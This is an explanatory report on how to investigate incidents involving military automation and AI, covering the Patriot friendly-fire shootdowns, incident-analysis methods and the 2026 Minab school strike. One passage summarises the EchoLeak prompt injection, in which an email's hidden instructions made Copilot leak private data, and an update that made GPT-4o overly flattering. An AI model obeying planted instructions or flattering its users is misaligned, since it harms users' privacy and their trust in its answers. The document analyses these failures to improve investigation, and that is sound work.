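How long to keep data depends on how late people may discover the harm. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds before they overwrite it. That works for crashes, which people notice at once, but an allegation of civilian deaths may reach a command weeks later. For civilian AI agents, Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for risky uses. Their example is Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would be too short for strike records, which armed forces should keep for years. They can delete most routine sensor data much sooner.

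A munition that explodes on its target destroys its own recorder. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes that such a weapon send its pre-attack data to the control station immediately. This fails if the enemy jams the link, and an autonomous weapon may choose its target after losing contact. The launching unit can still keep copies of the model, target list and settings it loaded, and of all data it received before contact ended. Investigators could then test the model on similar scenes, but they would not have the weapon's final camera images.

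Without such a record, even the type of attack can remain in dispute. Lawfare describes a March 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way. An authenticated record of the drone's mode and its operator's last command could settle much of the argument.

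### Recorders for autonomous systems

Robotics researchers have proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder can store sensor readings, the commands sent to the robot's motors, what the motors did, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Each operational record includes both the robot's time and the recorder's time, so investigators can correct for any difference between the two clocks.

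The draft standard would need changes before a military could use it. The field for decisions and reasons is optional, so a manufacturer could follow the standard without recording them. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data. Each record has a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage, but someone who alters the record can calculate a new checksum.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed that a record of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, but the internal states of a trained network are long lists of numbers, which investigators cannot read as reasons without further analysis. The paper also did not specify what to record, how often or for how long.

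Other industries began using recorders before they had settled everything the devices should record. Winfield and colleagues note that larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958 and that modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for vehicle recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. A military standard could likewise begin with the eight kinds of evidence in the table and add to them as investigators find gaps.

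The most detailed proposal for weapons comes from arms control. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) sets out ways to check whether states are obeying limits on autonomous weapons. In the version Altmann described in 2024, a "black box" at the control station stores what the operator saw, the commands, the names of the operator and commander, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. A second black box on the weapon logs each launch or shot. Separate "glass boxes" hold only hashes and times, which international inspectors can collect.

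A camera in the control room can capture things that software does not log. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising his hand. But Altmann's recorder is meant to prove that a person controlled a remotely operated weapon. A recorder for decision-support software would also need to store the model version, the inputs and the confidence scores, because a person can be fully in control and still approve a bad recommendation.

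### If an enemy captures the logs

The main military objection to logs is that an enemy could capture them and learn which disguises lower the model's confidence, how far the sensors can see and who approves strikes. An enemy who also got the archived model could test new disguises on it before using them in battle.

Altmann answers part of this objection. In his scheme, the state keeps the original data and at first gives outsiders only hashes. It hands over the originals when they no longer matter to the fighting, probably within about a year. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, but a short record is easier to guess. If the record can only be "approved" or "rejected", an enemy can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

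Encryption helps protect a drone's data if enemy soldiers seize it after a crash, whereas a policy of keeping data in national custody does not. The drone can carry a key that only encrypts data, while the key that decrypts it stays at the base. The drone can also delete each record once the base confirms that it has a copy. However, the drone needs a working model on board to recognise targets, and an enemy who captures the drone intact may learn more from that model than from an encrypted log.

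The objection is stronger for a central archive, which would collect the weaknesses of many systems in one place and attract hackers. A force can divide the archive, keep it off connected networks and limit who can search it, but some risk remains. Keeping no archive is riskier. An enemy could still discover some of the same weaknesses by watching which of its decoys draw fire, but the force would have no record of why its software targeted them.

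## Methods for finding causes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects, and the system can fire automatically. The software used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but in both shootdowns it misclassified the aircraft and the crew believed it, which is also the main danger with AI that recommends targets. Several inquiries described the causes differently, so the shootdowns are a good test of what each method of investigation can find.

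### The two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply, fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, from the software's classification criteria to misleading instructions for aircrew.

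Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. There are two public accounts of how this happened. Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), is that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

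In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns, gives a different account. He writes that radar interference created a missile track where there was no missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but had left the batteries in automatic mode. The battalion's tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target and found White's aircraft.

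The accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, but *Patriot Wars* is a personal account written 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### Fault-tree analysis

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst needs a precise description of the unwanted event and good knowledge of the system, plus failure rates if the aim is to calculate a probability. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, puts the conditions that could directly produce it below, and joins them with gates. An AND gate means that all the conditions must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.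 The analyst repeats this for each condition until there is no need to divide it further. The finished diagram shows every combination of failures sufficient to cause the event.

For the Tornado, the top event is "a battery fires at a friendly aircraft". Three conditions lead to it through an AND gate: the flight path matches the criteria for a missile, the battery gets no valid IFF reply, and the crew does not stop the engagement. The missing reply has an OR gate below it, because either the aircraft's equipment or the battery's could be at fault. The probabilities in this example are invented.

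| Event | Probability each time an aircraft passes a battery |
|---|---|
| A: flight path matches the missile criteria | 0.001 |
| B1: aircraft's transponder fails | 0.02 |
| B2: battery's IFF equipment fails | 0.01 |
| B: no valid reply (B1 OR B2) | 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298 |
| C: crew does not stop the engagement | 0.5 |
| Battery fires (A AND B AND C) | 0.001 × 0.0298 × 0.5 = 0.0000149 |

That is about one shootdown in 67,000 encounters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. If each sortie had passed one battery once, the chance of at least one shootdown would have been about 46%. The Defense Science Board thought the real number of possible encounters was in the millions, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. The tree also helps compare remedies. Criteria that matched a tenth as many friendly flight paths would cut the risk by 90%, while training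 that made crews half as likely to miss the error would cut it by 50%.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is often wrong. Patriot could also query aircraft in a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but this battery had not loaded the codes. The British board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the second mode would have failed too. In that case, an engineer who added the second mode to the tree as an independent backup with a 10% failure rate would be wrong to conclude that it cut the risk tenfold. The crew's decision was not independent of the software either, because their training had taught them to trust it.

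A fault tree can also reproduce a mistaken belief about the system. Anyone who drew one from the standby procedure would have put an AND gate above the F/A-18 shootdown, since the software had to select a target and a person had to approve the launch. If Hawley is right, that gate would be wrong, because bringing the launchers to ready was enough for the system to fire. Fault trees handle classification rules and IFF equipment well, but they include training and communications only as numbers that somebody has to guess.

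### Swiss cheese and HFACS

In James Reason's Swiss-cheese model, each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are holes, and the holes in several layers can line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's wrong decision, and have an immediate effect. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers may create years before anyone is hurt.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns this picture into a procedure. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US naval aviation, and the Pentagon later adopted its own version for mishaps. The analyst codes an investigation's findings from a standard list, starting with the act closest to the accident and working up through four levels. A safety office can then count the codes across many mishaps. The table sorts the two shootdowns by level, using Hawley's account for the F/A-18.

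| HFACS level | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Crew fires at a friendly aircraft, within the rules | Tactical director calls launchers to ready while the batteries are in automatic mode |
| Preconditions | No IFF reply, little time, and no direct link to headquarters | False missile track and pressure to act |
| Unsafe supervision | Training that neglected false alarms and threats specific to Iraq | Inexperienced people in key posts |
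| Organisational influences | Doctrine of firing early and trusting the system | The same doctrine, still in place after the first shootdown |

HFACS is strongest on training and management. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) supplies much of the evidence for its upper levels. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the crews' training. The Army's own board criticised that training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

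The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is much less useful for examining the software involved in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an RAF Tornado. The British board of inquiry found that the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the battery needed only those that Iraq might have. An HFACS analyst could code this as an organisational influence, but the code would not show how a descending Tornado met the criteria. The HFACS hierarchy is also better suited to accidents within one organisation, whereas this one involved an American battery, a British aircraft and airspace planners who had not allowed for the battery's position.

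Assigning codes also involves judgement. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same AI incident differently because the available categories overlap. A rise in the use of one code could therefore reflect a new investigator's habits. The Swiss cheese model can also mislead if people imagine that the slices are independent, since a single belief, that the system was always right, weakened several of Patriot's defences at once.

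### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) partly because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a person, an organisation or a program, issues commands, receives feedback and has a "process model", which is its representation of what it controls. Commands become dangerous when that model is wrong, when feedback is missing or when two controllers work against each other.

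Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident. It needs evidence about the events, as well as design documents, written rules and interviews at every level of the organisation. The investigator then:

1. defines the loss, the hazard behind it and the limits that should have prevented it;
2. draws the structure of who or what controlled what;
3. examines why each controller's actions seemed right at the time;
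4. looks for faults in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual change;
5. recommends improvements.

The analysis explains why the controls did not prevent the loss. Leveson has applied STAMP to another friendly-fire case, in which American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people.

CAST suits the F/A-18 shootdown particularly well. In Hawley's account, the tactical director controlled the launchers through the batteries and believed that "ready" only prepared them to fire, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. This could kill someone without any equipment failing. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to prevent a second shootdown, but the rule itself created the hazard. Separating the "ready" command from the order to fire, or showing a warning that the next launcher brought to ready will fire,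 would be a stronger remedy than telling directors to be more careful.

If Central Command's account is right, the centre knew it was launching missiles but was wrong about what was in the air. The two batteries' reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real. But if the same interference affected both radars, the second report did little to confirm the first.

Missing feedback also explains much of the Tornado shootdown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's crew lacked feedback too. Some power failures in the IFF system did not trigger a cockpit warning. A crew unaware of the failure could not use the procedure for flying without IFF.

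CAST gives no probabilities, and its results depend on how much of the control structure the investigator includes. Ding (2024) would extend the structure to procurement. He argues that choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to how software raised the risk of accidents in the Patriot shootdowns and on the USS Vincennes. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is far more likely. An investigator who examined only the Patriot battery would miss this history.

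### Accounts from the people involved

John Flanagan published the critical incident technique in 1954, having developed it from his work as a psychologist for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. The researcher states the aim of the activity and decides which events count and who should describe them. People who took part in or watched those events give specific accounts of the situation, what someone did and how it affected the result. The researcher groups the accounts and reports which kinds of behaviour helped and which did harm. Because the method covers successes as well as failures, a researcher would ask Patriot crews about labels they had rightly rejected as well as those they had wrongly trusted.

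Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a journalist with a Patriot unit in 2003 describes operators watching missile tracks that were sometimes friendly aircraft and sometimes nothing. The journalist recalls an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one person's recollection, but if the Army had collected a few dozen similar accounts from 1991, it could have learned what to look for.

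Hawley's team called its study a "critical incident assessment". The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school, and watched crews train. Unlike Flanagan's technique, which collects many first-hand accounts, the study looked for the background to two accidents. Its most useful findings concern automatic mode and training. As Patriot became more automated, its operators went from running engagements to supervising software, and the Army did not change their training enough to prepare them.

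People cannot describe what they never knew, such as a silent power failure or interference in the radar. They are also unreliable about time. The British board says that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals, and only time-stamped records could settle the question.

### The counterfactual test

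Investigators can decide whether something contributed to an incident by imagining the event without it, leaving everything else the same, and asking what would have happened. Some of the British board's answers to this question were much stronger than others.

| Factor | What the board thought a change would have done |
|---|---|
| No reply in the encrypted IFF mode | A reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement |
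| Early firing | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Limited communications | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Codes for the second IFF mode not loaded | Their absence increased the probability of the accident |
| Return route | Planners who considered the Patriots' positions might have chosen another route |

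Only the missing reply passes the strict test that the accident would not have happened without it. That test would exclude too much, because a contributing factor needs only to have made the incident more likely or worse. Even under this looser test, the missing codes may not have contributed to these two deaths. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, they made no difference to this Tornado. The board was still right to treat their absence as a problem, because loading them would have protected other aircraft. The looser test can also include too much, since there would have been no shootdown without the invasion. Investigators should keep only the factors that someone could reasonably have changed.

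Hindsight bias makes these judgements harder. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. According to Hawley, the Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a friendly jet. Central Command later said it would punish nobody.

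Hawley's own claim that the shootdowns were "waiting to happen" could be hindsight too. But he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he recalls a member of the investigating team saying that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He admits, however, that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

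Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by showing reviewers what the crew saw, in order and without the outcome, and by including cases where firing was correct. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles. Reviewers who see only the other two will think the errors were more obvious than they were. However, the crews did have one good reason at the time to doubt the software's label, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. An unidentified object was therefore far more likely to be friendly than the label suggested.

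### The dispute over root cause

A root cause is supposed to be the basic failure that set off all the others. Investigators often look for it by asking "why?" until they reach something they can fix. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not said how to conduct one.

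In the Tornado case, the root cause an investigator finds depends on the first question asked. Asking why the battery got no reply leads to a transponder that had probably lost power and a cockpit that gave no warning. Asking why the software classified the aircraft as a missile leads to criteria written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world. Asking why the crew did not wait leads to the Army's training, which had taught them to fire early.

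Central Command took the first approach, saying that a transponder failure had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British and American investigators had shared their information, yet the British board named eight factors. Defence minister Caplin (2004) presented the board's findings to Parliament and said that "no single cause was to blame". The press still preferred a single cause, as in The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004).

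Investigators can set priorities without declaring one factor the root cause, by estimating how many future incidents each repair would prevent. Without priorities, a commander given a list of eight factors doesn't know what to fix first, and responsibility can be spread so thinly that nobody acts. Naming a single cause gives the commander something to fix immediately, but that repair may not prevent other incidents. Repairing the Tornado's transponder would have done nothing for the F/A-18 if the track came from radar interference, as Hawley says. Narrower criteria would have protected any aircraft with a similar descent, not just that Tornado. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of IFF failure, which is better than repairing one transponder.

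The other extreme is the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that make some failures inevitable. Hawley applies this term to the Patriot shootdowns. It is a useful warning that one repair may not be enough. In a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software, his team again saw friendly-fire incidents and conditions like those of 2003. Other systems have the problem too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). But calling accidents inevitable does not help a commander decide what to do, and Hawley himself recommends longer training, tougher practice cases and earlier testing with real operators.

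### "Human error" and "AI error"

An investigator who attributes an incident to human error implies that someone could have acted differently, but has not explained why they acted as they did. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed hundreds of pilots' accounts of so-called pilot error and found that many pilots had confused one control with another. Better cockpit design could prevent those errors in a way that blaming the pilots could not.

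The Patriot crews had mostly done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board thought the system "too lethal" for people with such limited training, which points to the commanders who set the training standard. Hawley warns that calling something a "training problem" can also end an inquiry early. For years, officials involved in Patriot's development had dismissed evidence of poor human performance as a training matter that could be fixed later, but the problems mostly went unfixed.

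"AI error" has the same weakness. If software labels a school as a barracks, people chose the training data, approved the model for that use, and decided how much checking a recommendation needed. Organisations also make different choices with similar technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show how training and policy affect people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

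The opposite risk is that an inquiry explains everyone's conduct without holding anyone responsible. A safety investigator can leave guilt to the legal investigation, but should not use a bad interface to excuse an operator who skipped a required check out of laziness. Urgency can also justify acting on the immediate cause alone. If engineers confirm that a model version labels ambulances as troop carriers, the force should withdraw it that day and look for the deeper reasons afterwards.

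### A framework for AI agents

The older methods give an investigator no guidance on where to look inside an AI system. Ezell and colleagues try to provide that guidance for AI agents, using three classes of causal factor.

*System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions (the "system prompt") and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from a particular use of the agent. Examples are a vague task, a broken tool, outdated information or instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in the agent's behaviour. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The paper uses "cognitive" only as a label for behaviour and does not assume that agents think like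 people.

Suppose an agent recommends a strike on a former barracks because of an outdated record. The record is a contextual factor. If the scaffolding removed the date before passing the record to the model, that is a system factor. If the date was included but the agent still treated the record as current, it made an error of understanding. Each finding leads to a different repair. The classes can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose the one that best helps them find a remedy.

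Investigators need different information for each class of factor. Change logs and design documents mainly reveal system factors. User prompts, outside information and details of the tools mainly reveal contextual factors. The agent's outputs and written reasoning can help with all three classes, but the written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.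 Even developers with full access can be unsure of a cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, the company suspected that several apparently beneficial changes had combined to cause the problem.

The framework is still a proposal, and its one worked example does not show that two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. None of its classes is meant for the analyst who accepts a recommendation or the commander who wants targets faster, though these people matter most in a decision-support system. For a military incident, the framework would work best inside a CAST analysis, where the agent is one controller among several.

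### Inferring causes with language models

A military reporting system could receive far more reports than people have time to analyse, and a language model might be used to look for causes in them. Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis*, tried this with ChatGPT on reports from NASA's aviation reporting system. NASA's analysts had also named about 61% of the human-factors problems that ChatGPT named. The analysts had themselves worked from unverified reports, so this agreement does not show that either they or ChatGPT had found the true causes.

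Cloud computing allows a stronger test because engineers can often confirm what went wrong. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gathers diagnostic data about a fault, then uses a language model to predict the category of its cause. The tool was right up to 77% of the time on a year of incidents at Microsoft. Current models would probably do better than those in either study. But cloud services fail repeatedly in similar ways and produce detailed logs, which is rarely true of strikes.

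A better language model cannot make up for missing evidence. The AI Incident Database's entry on White's death, *Incident 445*, describes the Patriot as the US Navy's, although the Army operated the batteries. Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. A language model given only these sources would have no evidence of radar interference or of what "ready" meant in automatic mode. It might still produce a fluent explanation that blames the operators for confirming each other's mistake.

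To test an AI tool for finding causes, armed forces could give it only the first reports from closed investigations and compare its answers with the final findings. The test would need cases whose findings were not in the model's training data, because otherwise the model could repeat them. Until a tool passes that test, investigators can use it to suggest possible causes and the records that would confirm or rule out each one.

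## The Minab school strike as a test of review

A missile struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not published it. On 27 November it was still withholding its conclusions, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The public knows the findings only through press accounts, which rely mostly on anonymous officials.

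The fullest of these accounts is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people. Later articles in Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express mostly summarise Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

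### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It became a school, behind its own fence, more than a decade ago, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Military Times reported that Amnesty International dated the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the new walls and entrances were probably complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, which Reuters examined in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

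Some American analysts noticed the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that one analyst recorded them in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the main target database, MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as dating from the 1980s and still heavily dependent on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Old entries were not unusual, and target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

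The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019 and could already have shown the painted walls and the pitch. Newer images would have helped, but someone also needed to look closely at the old ones and ask what the building was.

American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, used it. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a software comparison of old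 and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one. If Centcom skipped vetting, the Pentagon could make it compulsory, but if the school passed vetting, the vetting itself needs to change.

The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had only days to assess and approve them, according to The New Indian Express. As a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day for three days would have had about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or less than nine minutes per review if each target needed five reviews.

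Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. The officials said that the site was entered into Maven under its old classification as a Guard facility, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, while Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. None of the three accounts shows what Claude did with the entry for Minab.

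People then reviewed the recommendation. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. No civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have caught the error.

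The first strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school decided to close and called parents to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The provincial governor put the attack at 10.45, but Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, recorded a surviving teacher's account that the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that the second missile hit the area where staff had taken pupils for shelter.

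The table shows how firmly the public evidence supports each step, and which records could settle what remains uncertain.

| Step | Standing | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A building on the base becomes a school | Inference from satellite images, which several organisations examined | None needed |
| An analyst notes the change in 2019 | Officials speaking to the press | The note and its date |
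| The target entry stays unchanged | Officials speaking to the press | The database's edit history |
| Centcom vets the target, or does not | Unknown | Centcom's vetting file |
| Maven recommends the site | Officials speaking to the press | Maven's inputs and outputs for the site |
| Staff rely too much on Maven | Officials describing the unpublished inquiry | Interviews, and logs of what reviewers opened |
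| American missiles hit the school | Finding of a published UN inquiry, consistent with a US commander's testimony | Launch and guidance data |

### The death toll

| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including a six-month foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| Iran's mission to the UN, November | 168 | Not given separately |
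| Iranian Red Crescent, in the weeks after the strike | 175 | Not given separately |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official count of 168, but Iran's UN mission was still using the old number in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. Airwars' minimum of 157 deaths is the most reliable because it identified every person by name and looked for sources beyond the prosecutor's list. Many of those sources are Iranian news outlets, some state-run, so its count is not wholly independent of the government. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although much of the press called the building a girls' school.

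### What the reviewers concluded

By early March, a preliminary American review had found that US forces were probably responsible. The full inquiry blamed faulty intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to Bloomberg. Officials also pointed to rushed preparation and cuts in civilian-harm staff. They described many smaller decisions that added up. The Air Force's inspector general had described the Kabul strike in much the same way, but he presented his findings far sooner.

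Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the Minab school strike that the United States was responsible, according to officials. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the explosion to an American attack in testimony to the House in May. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported calls in Congress for the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The next day, President Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. A separate review of the intelligence was also running late, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

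In October, sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, though others had described it as nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a clause in the House defence bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee. A fixed date would work better, because the 30 days do not start until the Pentagon calls the investigation complete. The committee would also have to decide how much of the report the public could see.

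In March, long before Bloomberg described the inquiry, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target list and missed the changes at the site. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He had separately warned that people might come to rely too much on machines and cut short their own review. Shanahan helped bring AI into targeting, so he has a reason to defend the technology, but his warning about relying on machines fits what the inquiry's officials later said.

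Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says nothing shows that its software failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and nobody has explained why. Palantir may be right about its contract, but it had former senior officers working at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Investigators should ask what those officers and the company's trainers told users.

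In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that, in striking the school, the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, which does not mean they knew it was a school. The mission thought they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's findings are not binding on any court.

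The mission's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If reviewers were highly confident that the site was military, they may not have been aware of a substantial risk. The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew the site had changed, but it does not show that the commander who approved the strike did. But a commander who knew that target entries were often years out of date and did not have them checked could fit the mission's description. The Pentagon's interviews should show who knew what.

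The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In Bloomberg's account, the main error was the old classification. Both accounts could be true, because an analyst who already believed that the building belonged to the Guard would have been more likely to believe a report that a commander was there. But if there was such a report, correcting the database would not remove every cause of the strike.

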